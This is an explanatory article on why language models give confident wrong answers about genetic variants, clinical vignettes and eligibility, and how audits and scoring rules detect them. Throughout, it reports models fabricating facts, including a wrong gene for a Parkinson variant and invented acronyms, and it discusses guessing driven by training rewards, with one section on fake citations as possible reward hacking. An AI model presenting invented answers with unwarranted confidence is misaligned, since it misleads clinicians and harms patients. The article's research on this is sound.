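# Why language models give confident wrong answers in clinical and genomic interpretation, and how audits detect them

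## What counts as a confident wrong answer, and what are the models asked to interpret?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. *A systematic review on the generative AI applications in human medical genetics* reports that developers have built chatbots to interpret genetic findings, analyze clinical data and answer medical questions from professionals and patients. Some of the output is false but reads exactly like true output. A confident wrong answer is a false answer given with a high stated probability or in wording that signals no doubt.

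*ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a confident wrong answer from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. In April 2025, the researchers asked it, "What is the clinical significance of rs34637584 in ClinVar?" The label rs34637584 identifies a one-letter change in DNA, and ClinVar is a public database of laboratories' conclusions about such changes. This change is in the gene LRRK2 and causes an inherited form of Parkinson disease. GPT-4o instead placed it in PTEN, a gene on a different chromosome, and linked it to PTEN hamartoma tumor syndrome, which raises the risk of several cancers. The researchers had instructed the model in their prompt to state explicitly when no data were available.

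### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a string like rs34637584 splits into several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one (often the most probable, sometimes a less probable one chosen at random), adds it to the text and runs the model again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds.

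The model's next-token probabilities come from training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then adjust them further to favor answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This process tends to reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The model then generates an answer one token at a time, and no step in that process checks facts. Some products add a search tool or paste database records into the prompt, which gives the model better text to continue from, but it still generates the answer the same way.

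### Errors against the supplied text and errors against the world

Researchers call this kind of false output hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. These are two different faults, and auditors have to look for them in different places.

An answer can lack faithfulness, the usual term for agreement with the text the user supplied, or factuality, which is agreement with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of unfaithfulness in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of it states that the agency rejected the vaccine. Anyone who has the article can catch that error. The PTEN answer is a factuality error.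 The question contained no text to contradict, so a reader could catch the mistake only by checking ClinVar or already knowing the gene.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a referral letter names the wrong gene and the model copies it into a summary, the summary is faithful to the letter but factually wrong. A model might also add high blood pressure to the summary of a chart that never mentions it. Even if the patient happens to have high blood pressure, the addition counts as a hallucination, because a doctor reading the summary assumes that everything in it came from the chart.

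Writers also define the common terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in different ways. Alansari and Luqman define an extrinsic hallucination as added material that the source neither states nor contradicts, and which may be true. Cossio defines it as material inconsistent with the training data or with reality.

Some definitions of hallucination also include confidence. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, a test of three chatbots on German medical exam questions, defines hallucination as the confident generation of false or fabricated information. Treating falsehood and confidence separately is more useful. If the gene is wrong, "This may be in PTEN, but check the database" is still a false lead, but it directs the reader to where the error will show up.

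### Three meanings of confidence

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose that after the words "The variant lies in the gene" the model assigns 0.55 to the token that begins PTEN and 0.10 to the one that begins LRRK2. These numbers measure how likely each token is to come next, and only indirectly reflect the model's confidence in the claim. If the model could phrase the same claim in five ways, the claim's probability is split among all five. A long answer has a tiny total probability even if it is correct, because the total is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Chat products rarely show users these probabilities.

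When a user asks how sure the model is and it replies "90%", it generates that figure as text, by the same process that produced "PTEN". The figure need not match the 0.55 probability the model assigned to that answer.

Most readers can judge whether an answer is right only by its tone, meaning the choice between "is", "is consistent with" and "may be", and tone is a poor guide. Cossio notes that models frequently give no indication that an answer is fabricated. In *ChatTogoVar*, by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, two healthcare professionals graded GPT-4o's answers to 150 questions about variants on scales from 0 to 10. The answers averaged 2.35 for accuracy, but 6.62 for logical consistency and 6.95 for clarity and conciseness. The study did not grade tone, so this evidence is indirect, but a reader who judged these answers by how well they were written would have trusted them far too much.

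The distinction matters for catching errors because one family of detection methods flags answers in which the model has low confidence. According to Alansari and Luqman, these methods often fail when the model shows high confidence in an incorrect response.

### Calibration and abstention

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration can be measured directly for token probabilities and stated percentages, but tone must first be converted to a number, for instance by having people rate how certain each answer sounds.

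The most common summary measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All of it comes from the 90% group, where a calibrated model would have made 10 mistakes and this one made 30.

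A model can have a low calibration error and still give a doctor no way to tell which answers to check. In the example, 130 of the 200 answers are right, so a model that attached 65% confidence to all of them, including the 70 wrong ones, would have a calibration error of zero. The score is also the same whether a model's confidence is 20 points too low or 20 points too high, even though in a clinic underconfidence mostly wastes time and overconfidence can keep a patient from getting the right treatment.

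A model can also abstain by declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient. For rs34637584, abstaining would have been less useful than the right answer but much less harmful than the wrong answer, PTEN. Abstaining because the model cannot produce a fact is different from reporting that nobody has established it. Someone could have looked up rs34637584 in ClinVar in a minute, but for a great many other variants ClinVar holds no firm conclusion, and "uncertain" is the correct answer.

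### How geneticists name and classify a variant

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence, a standard human genome that laboratories use for comparison. Everyone carries millions of variants, and nearly all are harmless. Interpreting a variant means deciding whether it causes disease, which first requires identifying the variant.

An rsID, such as rs34637584, is a catalog number from a database called dbSNP. Its digits carry no meaning: nothing in them points to a chromosome or a gene, and one rsID can cover more than one change at the same position. HGVS notation, which takes its name from the Human Genome Variation Society, describes the change itself. The Parkinson variant has three such descriptions:

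- chr12:g.40340400G>A gives the position on chromosome 12, where the letter G has become A.
- c.6055G>A gives the position within the part of the gene that codes for protein.
- p.Gly2019Ser gives the effect on the protein, in which serine replaces glycine at position 2019.

The last two can be checked against each other. Three DNA letters code for one amino acid, so amino acid 2019 starts at letter 2018 × 3 + 1 = 6055. Every description also depends on a particular version of the reference. Position 40340400 in the genome version GRCh38 has a different number in the older GRCh37. A shared standard keeps laboratories and clinicians from misunderstanding one another, and *HGVS Nomenclature 2024* (2025) lists finding patients eligible for a treatment as one benefit.

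Laboratories classify variants using a standard that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued in 2015 together with the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). It has five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). A variant is of uncertain significance (a VUS) if the evidence about it is insufficient or conflicting. This class covers variants with a 10% to 90% probability of causing disease, according to Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*.

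A laboratory classifies a variant by working through a list of criteria, each with an evidence code. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on this work, explains how to read the codes. The first letter gives the direction, P for pathogenic or B for benign. The next part gives the strength: VS for very strong, S for strong, M for moderate, or P for supporting. The number identifies the kind of evidence.

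| Code | Direction and strength | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| PS2 | Pathogenic, strong | The variant is new in the patient and absent from both parents |
| PS3 | Pathogenic, strong | Well-established laboratory studies show damage to the gene's function |
| PM2 | Pathogenic, moderate | The variant is absent or extremely rare in the general population |
| PP1 | Pathogenic, supporting | Relatives who have the disease also have the variant |
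| PP3 | Pathogenic, supporting | Several computer predictions agree that the change is damaging |
| PP4 | Pathogenic, supporting | The symptoms or family history point to a disease with a single genetic cause |
| BS3 | Benign, strong | Well-established laboratory studies show no damage |

*‘Truthsets’ for clinical validation of large-scale functional assays* explains that PS3 and BS3 rest on the same kind of experiment with opposite results. A code's strength can change with the case. Dukda, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Increasing pathogenic germline variant diagnosis rates in precision medicine* that PP1 gains weight as more relatives fit the pattern.

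The weight given to a single code can decide a variant's class. *A homozygous missense variant, p.Ser166Leu in the PRPF40B gene* reports a variant in a Turkish family with essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking. The paper applies two moderate codes (PM1, for a position in an important part of the protein, and PM2) and two supporting codes (PP2, for a gene in which harmless changes of this type are rare, and PP3), and calls the variant a VUS. Under the 2015 rules, two moderate and two supporting codes are enough for likely pathogenic. The VUS label fits only if PM2 is lowered to supporting, as ClinGen, a US program described below, has recommended since 2020. An audit that used this paper's label as its reference answer (the answer it treats as correct) would mark a model wrong for applying the 2015 rules as written.

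The 2015 version of the standard is still the one in clinical use, but a revision is under way. The draft, version 4.0, keeps the five classes and adds a points system for weighing evidence, according to ACMG (2025). It also splits the VUS class into high, mid and low. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) dates the launch of the draft's third pilot phase to July 14, 2026. ClinGen warns in a notice on the pilot tool that the tool is not for clinical use.

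In an earlier pilot, *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave laboratories the same evidence on 30 variants and collected about 26 classifications of each. When they merged the classes into three (harmful, uncertain, harmless), agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30. Agreement was lower on the finer scale, where one deletion drew 16 votes for likely pathogenic and 10 for the upper grades of VUS. The organizers picked the variants to test particular parts of the framework, so these figures do not describe routine work. Still, some disagreement between a model and a reference answer will reflect the difficulty of the case.

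### What ClinVar and ClinGen hold

ClinVar, which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information maintains, collects classifications of genetic variants from laboratories, clinicians, expert groups and researchers. By January 2026 it held more than 4 million unique variants. Mighton and colleagues report that 78% of them had a submission from only one laboratory. When several laboratories classify the same variant, they may disagree, and ClinVar then shows the conflict.

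ClinGen, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, is smaller and more selective than ClinVar. Its expert panels adapt the ACMG/AMP criteria to particular genes and diseases, read the published papers, and record which codes a variant does and does not meet, and why. Auditors can therefore compare a model's explanation, as well as its final label, with the experts'. ClinGen had classified 5,161 variants by January 2024, according to *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*. That is roughly a thousandth of the number ClinVar lists.

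About a third of reports from multi-gene tests include a VUS, according to figures cited by Mighton and colleagues, and 75% to 95% of the VUS that laboratories later reclassify move toward benign. A model that calls a VUS "pathogenic" is therefore probably wrong, as well as overstating the evidence. Calling a VUS benign can also do harm. *Lynch Syndrome as a Spectrum of Four Distinct Genetic Disorders* points out that in Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk, calling a VUS pathogenic leads to excessive surveillance and calling it benign leads to too little. The answer "uncertain" can be wrong too, as it would be for the Parkinson variant, whose effect is well established.

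### Deciding whether a patient is eligible

Eligibility criteria are the conditions for entering a clinical trial or receiving a test or treatment. A patient must meet every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. Researchers use these criteria to assemble a group of patients similar enough to compare, as Dukda and colleagues describe for genetic studies. The model receives the criteria and the patient's record, and must judge whether the patient meets each criterion and then whether the patient is eligible overall.

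An invented trial for Parkinson disease includes people aged 40 to 75 who have the disease and a pathogenic or likely pathogenic LRRK2 variant, and excludes anyone who has had a stroke in the past year. A 58-year-old with Parkinson disease and the variant p.Gly2019Ser meets all the inclusion criteria, but the record doesn't mention strokes. That might mean the patient had no stroke or that nobody recorded one, so the correct output is that the information is insufficient, and the next step is to ask the patient. If the genetic report had instead listed a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), the patient would be ineligible regardless of stroke history, because failing one criterion is enough to rule a patient out. Uncertainty about a variant can therefore lead to a definite "no" about eligibility. A model that upgrades the VUS to pathogenic gets both the variant's classification and the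 patient's eligibility wrong.

### Reasoning about a written case

Tests of clinical reasoning usually use a vignette, a short written description of a patient's symptoms, history and some test results. The model has to name the diagnosis or choose the next step. Exam vignettes come with a list of options, one of which is correct.

In the German exam comparison, one vignette described recurrent morning stiffness and enlarged finger joints, including those nearest the fingertips, without redness or swelling. Early 2025 versions of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT both answered arthrosis (osteoarthritis, the wearing down of joints), which was not among the options. The exam's answer was rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* lists arthrosis among the chatbots' plausible but incorrect answers. It was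 certainly an error on the exam, since the question limited the choice, but it is much less clear that it was the wrong diagnosis. Enlarged joints near the fingertips are typical of osteoarthritis, and rheumatoid arthritis usually spares them. A doctor with this patient would keep both diagnoses open and order blood tests and an X-ray, but the exam did not allow that answer.

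## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models learn to guess in the same way as students whose exams give no credit for blank answers. They also argue that the way a model learns from text makes it prone to false statements even before anyone grades it. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, revises the argument and adds experiments on newer models.

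The Nature version begins with a genomics question. In November 2025 the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. It stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes at once. The models answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none replied that it did not know.

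### Sorting true statements from false ones

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training. The mathematical part of the argument concerns the base model.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if everything in its training text were true, so false training text cannot fully explain them. They divide all the plausible statements of some kind, such as every sentence that gives a person's birthday, into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E.

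They then set up a sorting task, which they name Is-It-Valid. Half the statements in the task come from the training text and are true. The other half are random picks from E. Any language model can act as the sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and reject it otherwise. The share of statements that this sorter gets wrong is err_iiv, and for every base model

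err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the share of the training text they make up.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the sorter can make. If the sorter accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement's weight in the sorting task is half of 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's false output as to the sorter's error rate. If the sorter rejects a true statement, the model gave that statement too little probability. But when δ is small, the model gives the low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in the training text. The true statements in this group have a combined probability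 of at most |V|/|E| under the model, and the rest of the total goes to false statements.

The bound can be very tight, as the example of a single birthday shows. A model that has never seen the date assigns probability 1/365 to each day. The threshold is 1/364, so the sorter rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the task wrong. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

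A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This does not violate the bound. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears for this person in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound is negative.

Pretraining works against that escape. Its objective, cross-entropy, penalizes the model for giving low probability to the text that came next. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little weight overall, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty as that factor changes, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled.

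They call a small δ calibration, but it is much weaker than the agreement between confidence and accuracy that doctors would want. δ compares the model with its training text at one threshold. A chatbot that declines whenever it is unsure has a large δ, even though the answers it gives at 80% confidence may still be right 80% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

How often the sorter fails depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can recognize a misspelling it has never seen, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. The important quantity for arbitrary facts like birthdays is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text.

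The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population an observer has yet to see. If someone records 100 birds and 30 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 30% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of all the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

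err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a single question, taking the question with the fewest.

Suppose the questions ask which gene an rsID belongs to. An rsID's digits carry no meaning, so this is close to an arbitrary fact. Suppose also that the training text contains 100 million mentions of such facts (N = 10⁸), and 30 million of them concern an rsID that appears only once, so sr = 0.30. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so 2/|E| is about 0.0001. The natural logarithm of 10⁸ is 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 0.0146. With δ near zero, the error rate is at least 0.285. If the model had to supply the rsID instead, there would be far more possible wrong answers, but the bound would still round to 0.285.

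The theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 0.301 in this example. The model described in the proof memorizes every fact it has seen. For an unseen fact, it abstains at exactly the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. People writing about genes seldom say they don't know which gene is the answer, so a model that imitates their text well seldom says so either.

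The singleton rate of 0.30 is an assumption, and the real rate for variants could well be higher, given that 78% of ClinVar variants have a submission from only one laboratory. The theorem also assumes that users ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. A genetics clinic has more reason to ask about rare variants than well-known ones, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when that assumption fails.

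According to the Nature version, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely corroborates the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. *Innovation* (2026) restates Kalai and Vempala's earlier result that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate of facts missing from its training text, and derives further lower bounds.

The singleton rate is a poor explanation, though, for GPT-4o's error about rs34637584, the Parkinson variant, because many papers discuss it. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem with invented references. References should have a low singleton rate because authors publicize their papers in many places, yet models are notorious for fabricating them. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is likely because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Models may also store the digits of an rsID unreliably.

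How a model represents text can cause errors too. In ten trials in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Writing out the arithmetic should similarly help a model check the protein position against the DNA position in HGVS notation, but a model can't work out a gene from an rsID this way.

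### Why a variant's class is a different problem

The arbitrary-facts theorem gives no useful lower bound on a model's error rate in classifying variants. A question with five possible classes has four wrong answers, so 2/|E| is 0.5. With the same singleton rate of 0.30, the bound is about −0.21, and an error rate cannot be negative anyway.

Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. For C choices,

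err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

With five classes this becomes err ≥ 1.6 × opt(G). G is the family of sorters that a given type of model can provide, with any threshold, and opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the sorting task. If the best sorter does no better than a coin toss, opt(G) is 0.5 and the model gets at least 80% of classes wrong, as it would by picking at random. If the best sorter gets 5% wrong, the bound is 8%. There is no δ in this formula, so it also applies to chatbots after post-training. A model that must choose one of five labels has no "I don't know" to escape to. ("Uncertain significance" is itself one of the five labels, so it doesn't serve that purpose.)

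The value of opt(G) for variant classes is unknown, but it should be well below 0.5 because variant classes, unlike birthdays, follow patterns. A variant that is common in healthy people is almost always benign. A variant that cuts a protein short is often pathogenic if losing that protein causes disease. A model can learn these patterns and apply them to a variant it has never seen.

However, much of the evidence behind a class is arbitrary, in that no general rule can predict whether a particular laboratory tested a variant or how many affected relatives carried it. A model could therefore infer the right class from the type of variant, then invent a study to support it. An audit that checked only the class would mark that answer correct.

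### Why grading rewards a guess

Even so, a finished chatbot does not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training could in principle teach a chatbot to behave more like that system.

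One explanation is that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from saying they do not know. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average. Abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better even when p is one in a thousand.

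A review of ten widely used benchmarks found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

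Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the benchmark once as usual and once with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
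| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini ranks slightly ahead. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points while its abstentions fell by 61.7 points, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, which means it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

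This comparison also limits the argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowers its accuracy score. Benchmarks evidently influence developers but don't control them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, attributes the persistence of hallucinations only "partly" to evaluation.

### What the training reward does to confidence

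Scores are also used directly in training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces answers and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early sign that this can worsen calibration. Its plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an option closely matched how often that option was right. The match was worse afterwards.

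Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, report that right-or-wrong rewards also degrade calibration in more recent training methods. However, calibration improved slightly in an experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Before training, the model was right 31% of the time and had an average confidence of about 84%. A reward for correctness alone raised its accuracy to 44% and its confidence to about 90%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.46. The reward therefore did not cause this model's severe overconfidence, but it did not remove it either.

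Other rewards did much better. One of them, Log-1, used a logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence and brought the calibration error down to 0.06 and accuracy up to 72%. But with a purely logarithmic penalty, accuracy fell to 0.08%, even though the calibration error was only 0.005. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives no penalty under that reward, and wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, so a reward has to favor correct answers as well as honest confidence.

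Teaching a model to abstain can also make it less useful. A chatbot that refused every question about variants would be safe, but a laboratory could not use it. Hu and colleagues point out that training on "I don't know" can make a model withhold things it knows, while training only on correct answers pushes it to guess.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model how much a mistake costs. The question would come with a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

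p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering if its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75 the formula gives 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence. The Nature version uses 3.

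Some national exams have penalized wrong answers for years. The new idea is to state the penalty in the question. A model that isn't given the penalty can't suit every setting, because settings differ in how certain an answer needs to be. A student revising for an exam may want the model's best guess at a gene, whereas a laboratory writing a patient's report would want an answer only if it was nearly certain to be correct.

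Variant classification already has something like a confidence threshold. The uncertain class extends up to a 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic, so a laboratory that calls a variant likely pathogenic is claiming to be more than 90% confident. An ordinary benchmark doesn't account for this threshold, so if the reference answer is "pathogenic", a model scores zero whether it answers "uncertain" or "benign".

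In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on four leading models of the time, together with a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Arrows in the table run from the result with a single answer to the result with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, scoring stated |
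|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score under the stated penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

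The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but they still answered far too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. Adding "answer only if you are 90% sure" to a clinical prompt is therefore likely to improve the answers only partly.

*I-CALM* (2026) found a similar partial improvement with a different prompt, which offers the model a reward for abstaining and guidance on when to abstain. The model can still record a best guess separately from the answers it presents to the user. GPT-5 mini recorded many of its low- and medium-confidence errors as these separate guesses instead of presenting them. The prompt also helped GPT-4o mini, an older model, although that model gave most of the answers it presented, including many wrong ones, a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0.

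Researchers have also tried to train models to follow whatever threshold the user sets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same penalty formula as a training reward. It describes an earlier attempt in which researchers picked a random threshold for each training question and put it in the prompt. The model didn't learn a consistent strategy for different thresholds, which those researchers blamed on noise from sampling the whole range.

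Few of the tests that matter most to developers have changed. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), written a year after the original proposal, examined HELM, TruthfulQA and AbstentionBench, which measure calibration, truthfulness or abstention, and concluded that none of them scores declining to answer as a separate action on a leaderboard that ranks models. It recommends at least publishing the abstention rate beside accuracy, because two models with 85% accuracy behave very differently if one abstains 5% of the time and the other 40%.

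Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties have a practical weakness too, since real users rarely give a threshold. A doctor who types a question about a variant expects the model to understand that a wrong answer could harm a patient, and a benchmark that spells out the penalty can't test whether the model understands this without being told.

### What happens inside the model

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described a candidate for this signal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features was active by default when a user asked a question and led the model to say that it couldn't answer. Other features responded to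 familiar names and suppressed the first group.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name turned off the refusal and the model answered. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the refusal stayed on. They then activated the familiarity features artificially, and the model claimed that Batkin played chess. This intervention is the strongest evidence because it shows that the features cause the behavior.

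The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Many genetics questions are of this kind. For example, BRCA1 is a familiar gene, but thousands of its variants are obscure. The gene's name could switch off the refusal even when the model knows nothing about the variant, although the study covered only one model and did not test genetic questions.

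Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce confident errors. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, in three small open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Models of this size have hundreds of heads or more. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each head so that they could reduce that head's influence and see how the answers changed. They used multiple-choice questions, including two medical sets.

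The researchers sorted each model's answers by whether they were correct and whether the model was confident, and identified the attention heads that supported each group. They then switched off a few heads, usually six to eight, that had supported confident errors or contributed nothing to confident correct answers. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, LLaMA's calibration error was 0.096 after the change, compared with 0.120 for a standard correction that only rescales the probabilities. Accuracy was almost the same, at 73.1% and 73.6%.

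The improvement is real but small, and the study doesn't establish that models have separate parts for overconfidence. The heads linked to confident errors seem to be largely the same ones a model needs to answer any question. When Ren and colleagues switched off only those heads, accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped to 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 21%.

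Their definition of high confidence is also broad, covering anything from 50% upward. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on half of the answers it gives at 50% confidence. Some errors labeled "overconfident" were therefore ordinary mistakes by a model that had reported substantial doubt.

### Missing knowledge or a bad incentive

According to the theory, a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks the fact and because its training has taught it not to say so. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. The paper's design compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs.

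Other explanations compete with both. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists human feedback as one, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over truth. It also describes a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the correct answer on every possible input. This proof doesn't rule out a database system that never hallucinates, because the two results count errors differently. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct answer, which would presumably include "I don't know". For a clinic, the important distinction is between a wrong gene and no gene.

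An auditor can partly separate the causes of guessing by repeating a failed question with a stated penalty. If a model places a variant in the wrong gene, then abstains when told that a wrong answer loses nine points, it had some usable signal of its own uncertainty, but the default incentive to answer overrode it. If it repeats the wrong gene despite the penalty, changing the incentive in the prompt wasn't enough, and the safer remedy is to have it look the variant up.

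## Does a model's stated confidence show when its medical answer is wrong?

In tests from 2026, language models usually gave lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones on written questions, though often by a small margin. On some medical images there was almost no difference. This matters to a clinic that wants to check only the answers likely to be wrong. The usual plan is a referral rule, which accepts an answer if the model's confidence is above a cutoff and sends the rest to a human. The rule works only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

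A model can have a low calibration error without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so researchers also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

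### Ways to obtain a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot and takes little effort, but the wording of the request can change the number. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to answer science questions as an expert or as a layman. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower as laymen, although their accuracy was similar.

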